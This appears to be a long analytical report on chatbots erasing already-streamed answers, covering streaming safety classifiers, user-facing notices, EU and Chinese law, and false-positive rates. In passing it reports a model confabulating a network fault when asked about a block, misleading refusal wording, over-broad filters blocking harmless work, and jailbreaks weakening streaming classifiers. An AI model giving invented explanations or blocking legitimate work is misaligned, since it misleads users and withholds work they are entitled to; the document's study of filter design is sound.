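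The request for a recording was reasonable but hard to meet. One user recorded a deletion and posted stills from a story in which a hero frees a young man from an electronic collar. The stills show that the answer had reached the line "He is free" before it vanished. Another user was too slow to take a screenshot of the answer and captured only the warning. A third pointed out that because deletions are unpredictable, users would have to record every session to catch one, while Google could run the same test itself.

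Users kept posting daily reminders to the employee. On day 24 they were still asking for news, and after more than 200 messages one complained of "absolute silence". A user who had left and come back found that nothing had changed. But in the middle of the year, another user found the filter less harsh than two months earlier and wondered whether the criticism had worked.

The discussion had 219 replies in mid-May. A list under another post by Balinor later showed 322 replies and more than 22,000 views, with the latest activity on 20 November 2026. By then, the complaints extended well beyond fiction, as people who used AI Studio to analyse articles or correct spelling also reported losing whole answers and the quota they had used on them.

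### What the users couldn't know

Together, these reports show that products from four companies removed text after users had seen it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happened. One AI Studio user estimated that at least 70 percent of blocks were false positives, and *New Censorship in Google AI Studio* says the filter blocked more than half of its author's answers. Neither figure comes from a count that others could check, and people whose answers weren't removed had little reason to post. Even Reporters Without Borders, which chose its prompts in advance, didn't report how many answers disappeared.

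Users also can't easily show that a block was wrong. One reported that a request about a child eating ice cream with his mother in a café produced a complete answer, which then disappeared. The request is plainly harmless, but the post doesn't include the answer, which somebody would have to read to judge the filter. The story about the collar is also inconclusive, since its author admitted that the role-play walked "a fine line". The final sentences look innocent, but the filter may have reacted to something earlier, or to the user's own message.

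Guesses about the trigger are also hard to check because the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. A Persian speaker reported that AI Studio repeatedly blocked a request in Persian and accepted it in English. Russian speakers suspected words with a second meaning, such as the word for laundry, which can also mean underwear. The theory is plausible, and several people arrived at it separately. But testing it would require running matching requests many times in each language, because a model writes a somewhat different answer each time. Without such a test, a user who changes one word and then gets an answer can't tell whether the word mattered.

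Asking the model what happened doesn't help either. The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to name David Mayer and got the reply, "I'm not sure what happened there!" An AI Studio user who asked about a block got the reply that there were no filters on the model's end and that the cause was probably a network fault. The user thought this contradicted the warning, but a simpler explanation is that the model had no information about what the filter had done and produced a plausible guess.

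It is even harder for outsiders to judge a company's intent. Some AI Studio users thought Google had broken something by accident, while others thought it had decided to drive fiction writers away. When the terms of 23 March appeared with the phrase "not for consumer use", several users took them as Google's answer to the thread. Another user then found the same sentence in the archived version of 18 December 2025, almost three months before the change in AI Studio.

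## Does taking text back prevent harm, and can it be avoided?

Stopping an answer partway keeps the rest of it from every user. Erasing the text already shown helps only if someone has not yet read or copied it, so its value depends on who is reading and how far they have got.

### How much does a reader see?

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, slightly faster than in the earlier examples, and its answer breaks a policy from the first word. The reader manages 4 words a second. Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter promises a signal within about 1,000 characters, or 250 tokens. Ignoring the time the erasure itself takes:

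words read = reading speed × (delay in tokens ÷ writing speed) = 4 × (250 ÷ 50) = 20

A check that runs only at the end of a 2,000-token answer leaves far more time.

| | Signal after 1,000 characters | Check at the end of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time before erasure | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Words sent to the screen | About 190 | About 1,500 |
| Words read | About 20 | About 160 |
| Text a receiving program gets | All 250 tokens | All 2,000 tokens |

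The model writes about nine times as fast as the reader reads. If the violation begins at the 200th word, the signal comes about 10 seconds into the answer, when someone reading in order has reached only the 41st word. With a 5-second delay, that reader sees a violation only if it begins within roughly the first 22 words.

Few people read straight through from the beginning. They jump to the numbered steps or the block of code, and they can read a phone number in a second or two. They also have more time when the model is slower. At 10 tokens a second, the same 1,000 characters take 25 seconds to appear, which is enough time to read 100 words.

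Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that intercepting output after it has been sent is too late, because the breach has already happened. This is true if the recipient is a program, which has every word as soon as it arrives, but overstated for a person, who may have read only 20 of the 190 words on the screen.

### Whom does erasing protect?

Someone who wants the forbidden text can record the screen or save the stream with a few lines of code. Researchers captured DeepSeek's answers before they vanished, and an AI Studio user recorded a deletion. Erasing the text from the screen doesn't affect a saved copy, so only stopping generation limits what such a person gets. If a dangerous procedure has ten steps and generation stops after the third, the model never writes the other seven. But stopping may not help when the harmful text is short, such as a one-word password or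 a recipe that fits in 190 words.

An ordinary reader gains more from a retraction. If an answer turns cruel or graphic, erasing it spares her the part she hasn't reached. It can't undo what she has read, as Kevin Roose showed when he described Bing's deleted messages in a newspaper. Erasing bad advice can even do harm. A father who has just read the wrong dose of a child's medicine may act on it, and he can't tell from a blank screen that the dose was wrong.

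Erasing works best for people who come to the screen later. Suppose a mother asks about a murder case, the answer becomes gory, and she puts the tablet down. If the app only stops the answer partway, her seven-year-old son can pick up the tablet and read what is already there. Erasing the text prevents this, provided the app also removes it from the chat history. Erasing does less for a boy who types the questions himself, because he is watching as the words arrive, so he needs the answer to stop earlier. Li and colleagues, whose classifier counts suspicious tokens, recommend stopping after fewer of them in children's services than in customer service.

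The manager of the photographer's hall has a different interest because he isn't in the conversation. If the answer gives his private number, erasing it quickly probably does protect him, since most people don't memorise a number they weren't looking for, although the photographer could copy it in the five seconds or so before it disappears. Erasure probably protects him less from an accusation that he steals from his guests, because the photographer will remember it without the text and may repeat it. In both cases, copies may remain in the developer's program and on the provider's server.

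Erasing is therefore worth doing for upsetting or private text. Against a person who deliberately asked for dangerous instructions, it is close to useless.

### Holding back one sentence at a time

The surest way to avoid retracting a sentence is to check it before showing it. The usual objection is that this adds delay, but the system in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides most of it. It buffers tokens until punctuation ends a piece of text, then checks the answer so far while the model writes the next piece. The user sees each piece only after it passes.

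The pieces average about 10 tokens. In simulations with 160-token answers, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for all 16 checks would have added 576 milliseconds. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next one added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the model took longer to write a piece than the classifier took to check one. The simulations used an average checking time, so a busy service could be slower.

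At 50 tokens a second, the user would see the first piece about a quarter of a second later than they would see the first word under parallel filtering. That delay is small compared with the several seconds a 200-token chunk would add.

A product could release the first sentence quickly and then check much longer passages, which would give the classifier more context without annoying most readers. Once 190 words are on the screen, someone reading 4 words a second has more than 45 seconds of text left and wouldn't notice a 5-second check on the next passage. People who skip to the end would wait a few seconds longer.

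Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 full and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm, and trained their classifier on it. They cut answers off after different sentences, most often near the point where harm first appears, and labelled each fragment safe, uncertain or unsafe. They tested the classifier on StreamSafe's test set and four outside collections.

It flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, averaged over the five collections. The flag came after 5% to 27% of the answer, depending on the collection. It also flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point, and 15% in the worst collection.

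The classifier's average F1 score on complete answers was 88.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags.

Training on partial conversations as well as complete answers raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, an outside collection.

Holding text back doesn't help when the classifier passes a harmful sentence. On the collection where it did worst by this measure, Yu and colleagues' classifier still hadn't flagged about 7% of harmful answers after six sentences. The app would have displayed all six, and if the classifier then flagged the seventh, the developer would again have to decide whether to erase them.

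### Checking every token

Li and colleagues' classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, checks text before a sentence ends. They trained it on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, and kept a tenth for testing.

Labelling single words is hard because few words are harmful on their own. Li and colleagues had a language model pick out the harmful sentences, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful and the rest as harmless. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that a manual inspection found substantial errors in these labels.

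On the test pairs, the largest version of the monitor had an F1 of 97 on harmful answers. It caught roughly half of them within the first tenth of the answer and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it caught them 18% of the way through, which would be 360 tokens into a 2,000-token answer, or about 7 seconds.

These shares are measured from the start of the answer, though, so they don't show how soon a flag follows the start of the harm. A flag at 18% is late if the harm began with the first word, but premature if the harm begins halfway through.

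To test for premature flags, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers, then compared those positions with where classifiers stopped the answers. Li and colleagues' monitor tended to stop answers before the harmful part, as did a large version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open classifier that most later work uses for comparison.

Fang and colleagues found that the monitor's F1 averaged only 74.5 on three outside collections and was below 60 on one of them. They were promoting a rival system, but bias can't easily explain a drop that large. Part of the drop may come from disagreement over what counts as harmful. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one of their own classifiers, they attributed about a fifth to wrong labels in the tests and nearly as many to differences in policy.

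### Forecasting harm from the opening words

StreamGuard, the classifier in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates where an answer is heading. Its training examples come from four public collections. For each partial answer, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each, and another classifier scored the 16 results between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The average became the target that StreamGuard learned to predict:

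expected harm = sum of the scores ÷ number of continuations

If 12 of 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must" scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even though those words contain no instructions. An opening such as "The" would get a low target because most of its continuations are harmless.

The timing test used 813 harmful answers from Qwen3Guard's public test set, in which people had marked the sentence where each answer became harmful. A flag counted as on time if it came before that sentence ended. The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The corresponding Qwen3Guard-Stream model missed 7.9%. Most of a harmful sentence can appear on the screen before an on-time flag, so these figures don't measure how many answers would have needed no retraction.

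StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5 on this test reflects only the harmful answers it missed, because the test contains no harmless ones. A program that flagged every answer at the first word would score 100. The marked sentence is also the first one in 91% of the examples, so the test has few answers that start well and go wrong later.

In other tests, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, and its average F1 across six collections was 81.9. Using the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average reduced misses to 3.8% but raised false positives on the harmless set to 6.8%.

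### Is the classifier reading the answer?

A classifier can appear to detect harm quickly because it is reacting to the question rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

The first classifier, trained on ordinary data, got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In almost all the rest it flagged both answers or neither, and it never flagged only the safe one, which suggests that it was basing its decisions on the prompt they shared. It typically flagged a harmful answer 40 tokens before the harm began. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers in its training data began with safe text, so training did little to discourage early flags.

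FineHarm carries a similar risk. All but 160 of its 12,837 harmful answers respond to harmful prompts. A program that judged only the prompts and flagged every harmful one would catch almost 99% of the harmful answers but also flag 37% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues' monitor flagged only about 2% of the harmless answers, so it must use much more than the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues retrained their classifier on pairs of examples that differed only in the answer, then released an average of the old and new versions. Across six collections, the released version still misses 19.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless ones.

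They also found that choosing a classifier by its overall score, F1, can mean picking the one that is worse at detecting harm that starts mid-answer. In an earlier round of training, switching from the average to the retrained version alone raised detection of this harm from 48% to 73%, but F1 fell from 81 to 76.

The share of harmful answers a classifier misses also depends heavily on how many false alarms its operator accepts. *Predict, Don't React* reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model missed 9.6% of the same 813 harmful answers at its published setting. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) ran the model on those answers with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a sample of harmless answers, and it missed 15.3%. When they lowered that limit to 1%, it missed 39%.

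Delay was a much smaller problem. At the 5% setting, the typical flag came 7 tokens after the harm began, or about a seventh of a second at 50 tokens a second, which is too short to read a word. A harmful answer that the classifier misses runs to the end, so a 500-token answer exposes about 70 times as much text. With a classifier this fast, most of the harmful text that users see will probably come from answers that are never flagged and therefore never retracted.

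Fast checking takes extra computing power. On a single graphics card, running a separate classifier as large as the model made each token take 84% to 89% longer. Zibakhsh and colleagues cut the slowdown to about 3.5% by having the classifier share most of the model's calculations. Ant Group's SingProbe reads the model's internal states and slows the model by less than 0.5%. Both need access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from another company can't add them.

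SingProbe's results also depend heavily on the test. Its makers built SingStreamBench, a set of 210 manually checked answers that includes long safe openings, some leading to harm and some not. SingProbe beat Qwen3Guard-Stream there, but on the 813 answers, with the same 5% limit on false alarms, it caught 71.8% and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7%. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the language model that marked where harm begins in SingStreamBench also labelled SingProbe's training data. The 813 answers come from the Qwen3Guard team's test set, so each classifier did better on its own developers' test.

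Most of these tests replay stored answers. When SingProbe monitored a model as it wrote, its average F1 was 64.5, compared with 87.3 on stored answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because few of the live answers were harmful and the researchers had to treat the majority verdict of other classifiers as the correct label.

*FreoStream* (2026) reports that streaming classifiers perform worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. People who use jailbreaks are also the most likely to save the output as it streams, so erasing it afterward is useless in the cases where the classifier is weakest.

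### When is it reasonable to show text first?

Parallel filtering suits a novelist's drafting tool or a programmer's assistant inside a company. The user is an adult who asked for the text, and briefly seeing a bad sentence does little damage. The classifier checks text after it appears, so it can wait for the end of a paragraph and should stop fewer harmless answers. Users also see the text the filter flagged, so they can tell when it was wrong.

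Speed is a weaker reason to show text before checking it than it used to be, now that a sentence-by-sentence check may add a quarter of a second of delay. The extra computation may matter more, because Yu and colleagues' method runs the classifier 16 times on a 160-token answer, while a check at the end runs it once.

The case against parallel filtering is strongest when a single exposure can do lasting damage. Suppose a woman is hiding from a violent former husband, and he asks a chatbot where she lives. If the answer contains her address, he can read it in two seconds, and he mainly learns from the erasure that the address mattered. The time saved on thousands of harmless answers doesn't make up for the harm to her. The same is true of a missing step in making a pathogen, or a suicide method shown to a teenager. A product that might produce such text should hold it back, even if it shows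 everything else immediately.

Lenin and colleagues likewise suggest a short buffer for the most severe policies. A provider could run a strict check for those few categories before releasing the text, and check for profanity or copyright problems more slowly in the background.

Some rules don't need a classifier's judgement. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a method that checks text against fixed patterns and blocks the piece that would complete a forbidden combination. In more than 100,000 test cases, the method always made the same decision as a full rescan of the text. Checking a 16,384-character answer in 64-character pieces took 30 milliseconds in total.

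Such a check could suit account numbers, which have a fixed format, but it can't recognise a paraphrase. It also withholds only the last piece. If a 16-digit card number arrives in four pieces, the first 12 digits are on the screen before the pattern is complete, so a developer would still need to hold back a few extra characters.

In doubtful cases, an app could freeze the display and run a second check before erasing anything. *PGuard* (2026) describes a design with such a check, in which a lightweight classifier scores all text and passes only flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it. A reader with 40 seconds of unread text wouldn't notice the freeze, and if the first flag was wrong, the answer would continue.

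Neither a buffer nor a pause helps with text that becomes harmful only because of what follows. An answer might list some cleaning products in its first paragraph and explain in its fourth how to combine them into a poisonous gas. The list was fine when the app released it. When the classifier checks the fourth paragraph, the app can still withhold the instructions, but the ingredients are already on the screen.

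## What should the user be told?

Users may remember text after a product removes it, so the product should explain the removal. A good notice says that the product removed text, that an automatic check made the decision and may have been wrong, and whether acting on the text could be dangerous. The notices that users of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Google AI Studio have reported leave out most of this, and some are misleading.

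### From a blank space to a full explanation

| Disclosure | Honesty | Usefulness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent removal | Hides that anything happened | None | The reader acts on the text, or blames their own device |
| Generic error | Hides the cause | The reader knows the answer has gone | The reader tries again and loses the next answer too |
| False reason | Misleads about the cause | Less than none, because the reader looks for the wrong remedy | The reader stops believing other notices |
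| Marker of removal | True but incomplete | The reader knows that the product withdrew the text | The reader guesses at the reason |
| Marker with a category | True if it presents the category as a suspicion | The reader can decide how to treat what they read | It sounds like an accusation |
| Full explanation | True only as far as the company knows the reason | The reader can check or dispute the decision | It repeats the harmful text |

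The more a notice explains, the more it also helps someone who is probing the filter.

Silent removal hides a retraction only from users who weren't watching. The photographer who saw three sentences disappear knows that something happened, but a colleague who looked away for five seconds does not. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, describes the same problem on social media, where users may not realise that any moderation has taken place.

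A generic error message is only slightly better. When ChatGPT wiped its answers about David Mayer, it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response," which was true but didn't show that a filter had acted. A user who mistakes the message for a technical fault will probably ask again.

DeepSeek's "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" is worse, because it replaces an answer the chatbot has just written. Most readers will take "scope" to mean what the chatbot can do rather than what the company allows, even though they have just watched it answer. The word "my" also implies that the model made the decision, when a separate filter almost certainly did.

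Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that other Chinese chatbots word their blocks quite differently. Slides from Censored Planet Lab show a range of responses to the prompt "Tell me about mass surveillance in China". One is DeepSeek's sentence. Another warns that the "input text data may contain inappropriate content", and others are bare codes such as "finish-reason:content-filter". The codes are the least friendly messages, but only they identify a filter as the cause.

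### Whose text broke the rule?

A notice can accurately disclose that a filter intervened and still wrongly blame the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that the company scans prompts, uploads and the model's own answers. When it finds a problem, it typically blocks the response or warns the user that "your content may violate our usage policies". Calling it "your content" is unfair if the model wrote the text that was flagged.

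One ChatGPT user described this experience in *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The user had made simple requests, such as for an email about a survey deadline. ChatGPT wrote an answer, immediately deleted it and displayed a message that the request might violate policy. The user started taking quick screenshots. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filter reacted to the request or to the draft, but it would have been safer for the message to refer to "this answer" than to "your request".

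OpenAI words a newer notice more carefully. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that seeing the notice "does not by itself mean" the company has found a violation. When OpenAI pauses an agent, it also tells users that the pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Both statements are accurate, since the classifier has only flagged a possible problem. They are also short enough to go in the notice itself, so a worried user wouldn't have to look for a help page.

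Anthropic's explanations name the suspected harm. Its sample for developers reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The word "could" is suitably cautious. Anthropic also tells developers that harmless security work can set off the same classifier, but the sample leaves this out. Both "declined" and the stop reason "refusal" fit badly when the block comes partway through an answer.

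In Claude's own apps, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, so they can tell they are getting a less capable model and decide whether that matters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the model picker then stays on the fallback model, so the change remains visible for the rest of the conversation.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to do more work to label every answer with the model that wrote it. After a conversation switches to the fallback model, the API can send later questions straight to that model for about an hour. Those later answers don't contain the marker for a switch, because no model declined the questions. A developer who displays a notice only when the marker arrives will tell the user about the first substitution and none of the others. To label them all, the program must read the field that names the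 model.

A full explanation is often impossible because nobody has one. A classifier returns a score and perhaps a category, and the developer may receive even less. A company could have a language model write a reason, but that reason might be a guess. When an AI Studio user asked Gemini about a block, for example, its guess was a network fault. A detailed notice can also repeat the harm. If an app notifies a violent man that it has removed his former wife's current address, the notice confirms that the address was right.

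Even without the classifier's reasoning, the app can tell the user which passage it removed, under which rule, and that the decision was automatic, and it can give them a reference number. OpenAI asks people who complain about repeated mistaken blocks for the exact safety message, the time, and the request ID if they have it. A user whose answer disappeared without a message can't supply the safety message.

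### Does the reader need a warning?

A silent deletion may even increase the father's trust in the wrong dose of his child's medicine, because some people take a deletion as a sign that the text was true. MRC Free Speech America, for example, treated DeepSeek's deleted answer about a protest almost as a confession.

He therefore needs a warning, but it is hard to word. Most safety classifiers look for breaches of policy and don't know whether a statement is true. If they flag a correct dose, a notice that the answer was wrong would be false and possibly dangerous in its own right. An app can honestly say only that the text may be wrong or unsafe to act on. For the father, it could read:

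"We removed part of this answer after it appeared because an automatic check flagged the medical advice in it. The check makes mistakes, but please don't use the dose you saw until a pharmacist has confirmed it."

The right warning depends on the category:

- For medicines, chemicals or electrical work, the reader should stop and check before doing anything.
- For an accusation, such as the claim that the hall's manager steals from his guests, the app should call the claim unverified and ask the reader not to repeat it.
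- For a private address or phone number, it should say only that it removed personal information, without commenting on whether the details were correct.
- For song lyrics, a marker is enough. Nobody is in danger from half of "Hey Jude".

If every retraction came with a danger warning, users would soon learn to ignore them. The photographer, told that his lighting advice might be unsafe, would dismiss the warning, and might also dismiss the next one when it concerned a chemical. Designers should therefore save danger warnings for text that could hurt someone who acts on it.

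Even a clear warning may not undo the effect of what the father has read. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) distinguishes between the status people give a claim and the influence it continues to have. Psychologists have found that false information can keep shaping people's reasoning after they have read and understood a correction, which they call the continued influence effect.

In classic experiments published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. The correction worked better when it came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

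These experiments probably indicate the direction of the effect for retracted AI output, but not its size. The participants received an explicit correction, so a silent deletion should leave at least as much influence. But the paint and gas explained an event in a story, and people may hold on to such a detail more firmly than to a sentence they saw for five seconds. Recalling a dose to use it is also a different task from explaining a fire.

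As the finding about arson suggests, the app should give the father something to replace the retracted dose, such as the dose from an official leaflet or a pharmacist's phone line. If it only tells him to disregard the number, he has a sick child and no other number to use. A fallback model could supply the right dose, but it should also say plainly that the earlier one was wrong. Otherwise he has to choose between two numbers.

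### Do explanations make people trust the product?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a chatbot withdraws an answer they have started to read. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that refuse to answer and from platforms that delete users' posts.

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot answers on seven-point scales. The questions looked innocent, such as a request for classic jokes, but the researchers gave participants either a harmless or a malicious motive for asking. The chatbot answered fully or in one of four more guarded ways.

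Flat refusals such as "I can't answer that" got the worst ratings. Refusals with a reason did somewhat better, especially on transparency. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out the specifics, did best of the four. They reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Earlier work that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises also found that brief denials frustrate people more than informative ones.

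Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything has been withheld. Participants preferred it to an open refusal, which is awkward for anyone who values candour. This approach won't work for a retraction, because the user has already seen the specific version and would notice if a vaguer one replaced it.

Participants' ratings depended most on whether the response matched what they expected. The motive they were assigned made almost no difference. Although the experiment didn't test this, the result suggests that a retraction could annoy people more than a refusal does, because an answer that has begun creates an expectation that the deletion breaks.

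Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied what happens when a chatbot refuses more often. They gave 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Some answers were correct and others false. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason.

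When the chatbot refused two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, which is still low. When it refused four, more than a fifth of the questions, satisfaction went from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation probably won't make users satisfied with a filter that retracts output as often as some AI Studio users reported.

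The refusals did less damage to the chatbot's reputation. Participants' overall rating of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, didn't differ significantly between the five groups, although those with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the chatbot that never refused. The refusals also didn't lead participants to regard the remaining answers as more accurate.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A company that chose its notices by user satisfaction could therefore end up with notices that please users but leave them misinformed.

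The reasons in this experiment were made up. The researchers had the chatbot cite either too little information or conflicting information, and rotated the two across the questions. People still liked the refusals better. A false reason for a retraction might please users just as much, at least until they found out, so these results support giving a reason but not necessarily an honest one. The case for honesty depends on what the user does next. Someone who believes the topic was beyond the chatbot's scope won't check a dangerous instruction they remember.

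In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert's 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, quoted in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, found that explanations for removals often teach people a community's rules, and linked these explanations to fewer removals later.

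Explanations also seem to affect onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) analyzed 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities and found that people who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed went on to post more than similar people who hadn't.

In the most recent of these studies, however, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 (*Who, Why, and How*). Users were most likely to keep posting within the rules when the removal notice came from a bot, and most likely to post much less when it came from an anonymous team account. Telling users that a machine made the decision may therefore do little harm. But the study was observational, and bots may handle simpler cases.

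Zhou and colleagues also found that longer explanations, which helped in routine cases, could backfire after serious violations. Of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested, 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Every event came with some message, so the study can't show the effect of sending no message.

These findings apply only loosely to chatbots. A Reddit user wrote the deleted post, so an explanation can teach them to write the next one differently. The photographer didn't write the sentence about killing the lights and can't teach the model to avoid it. He mainly wants to know whether the advice was sound, which isn't a question for people whose own posts were deleted.

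A fairly cheap experiment would fill much of the gap. Researchers could show participants an answer containing a wrong but harmless fact, withdraw it after five seconds, and vary the notice from none to a full explanation. Ten minutes later, they could ask a question whose answer depends on that fact. The results would show which notices stop people from using what they read, and which ones they like.

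### Does European law require a reason?

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the company relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest it, none of which appear in a message like "Beyond my current scope."

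However, the duty applies to information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user, and an AI answer comes from the company's own model. On a plain reading, Article 17 therefore doesn't require the company to give the user reasons for retracting an answer.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), however, argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the custom versions of the chatbot they build. If that is right, Article 17 covers some of what ChatGPT does, but storing a user's question doesn't turn the model's answer into the user's information. The case for applying Article 17 to an answer is stronger when the answer consists mainly of the user's own words, as when someone uploads an essay and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling.

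The case for applying Article 17 is even stronger when a user tries to publish a chat. OpenAI may prevent people from sharing a chat that contains a problematic prompt or answer. This looks much like a platform limiting the visibility of a user's post, although the model wrote part of the chat. Closing an account over what the user typed falls more clearly within Article 17, provided the service counts as a host.

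OpenAI says its EU Digital Services Act report for 2024 covered ChatGPT account closures and moderation of particular features. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT's chat interface, among other services, and states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". It is unclear from the letter whether these include decisions to withdraw an answer.

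A more recent decision brings ChatGPT under stricter rules but doesn't answer the question. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, children and mental well-being.

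The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Regulators could then ask OpenAI how often the chat function withdraws answers and what people are told. But a risk assessment doesn't give the father a right to a reason. The designation alone doesn't make Article 17 apply either, because lawyers still disagree about whether a search engine is a hosting service.

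### What does Chinese law require?

China's rules are much clearer about removal. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it and to remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

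Those duties are listed in the order they would apply to a streamed answer that fails partway through. Stopping generation and transmission would leave the first half on the screen, and the duty to remove seems to call for erasing it too. The article doesn't explicitly mention text the user has already received, but a cautious company would probably not leave it there. Reporters Without Borders says Chinese technology companies have to keep their algorithms in line with official censorship.

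Article 14 doesn't require the provider to tell the user why the text disappeared, though it does list warnings among the steps a provider should take against users who break the law. Article 15 requires a way for the public to complain, with published time limits and a reply, so a user who notices a retraction can at least ask about it.

Neither article requires DeepSeek to give a false reason, so it could comply by showing a notice such as "We removed this answer to comply with the law." It may prefer vaguer wording because users who saw that notice beneath a half-read answer about Tiananmen Square would learn exactly which history the state prohibits.

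The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't obviously require DeepSeek to erase an answer shown to a user in New York, but DeepSeek has erased answers for Western testers.

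## Who bears the cost of a mistaken retraction?

Most retractions can be mistakes even when the classifier is rarely wrong, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. The customer usually pays for the retracted text whether or not the retraction was a mistake, and complaining about a mistaken one rarely gets the text restored.

### Why most retractions can be mistaken

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, and 1,000 of them violate policy. The classifier catches 900 of those. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 999,000 answers, which is 1,998. If the app retracts everything the classifier flags, it makes 2,898 retractions:

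share of retractions that are mistaken = 1,998 ÷ (1,998 + 900) = 69%

On these assumptions, when a user sees an answer disappear, the filter was probably wrong, even though it removes only 1 in 500 harmless answers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Correct retractions | Mistaken retractions | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,998 | 69% |
| The classifier catches all 1,000 violations | 1,000 | 1,998 | 67% |
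| 10,000 answers violate policy, and it catches 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,980 | 18% |
| It wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless answers | 900 | 200 | 18% |

The share of retractions that are mistaken depends mainly on how the false-positive rate compares with the share of answers that break the rules. Catching every violation would barely change it. The same filter would therefore make a larger proportion of its retractions by mistake in a homework app, where violations are rare, than on a site where many people try to provoke them.

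A rate of 0.2% is also optimistic. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on unfinished text wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless answers in their tests. If it did the same with these answers, 95% of its retractions would be mistaken. So the AI Studio user who guessed that at least 70% of blocks were false positives may have been right, even if the filter was quite good.

Moderation mistakes affect some users more than others. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026) describes a forensic engineering firm whose searches for forklift accidents kept failing because Microsoft's violence filter reacted to the case descriptions. The firm's records describe real accidents in the same terms as court documents and insurance claims. An average of one mistake in 500 doesn't reflect how often a filter fails a firm whose ordinary work resembles a violation.

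Classifiers also remove some harmless answers without making an error. Anthropic calls the safeguards on its Fable models "intentionally broad" and blocks a large fraction of biology questions that could serve either research or weapons. It doesn't recommend these models for professional biology research. If a virologist loses an answer about a vaccine, the policy may be working as designed, so the lost answer might not be counted in the false-positive figures.

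### Paying for text that disappeared

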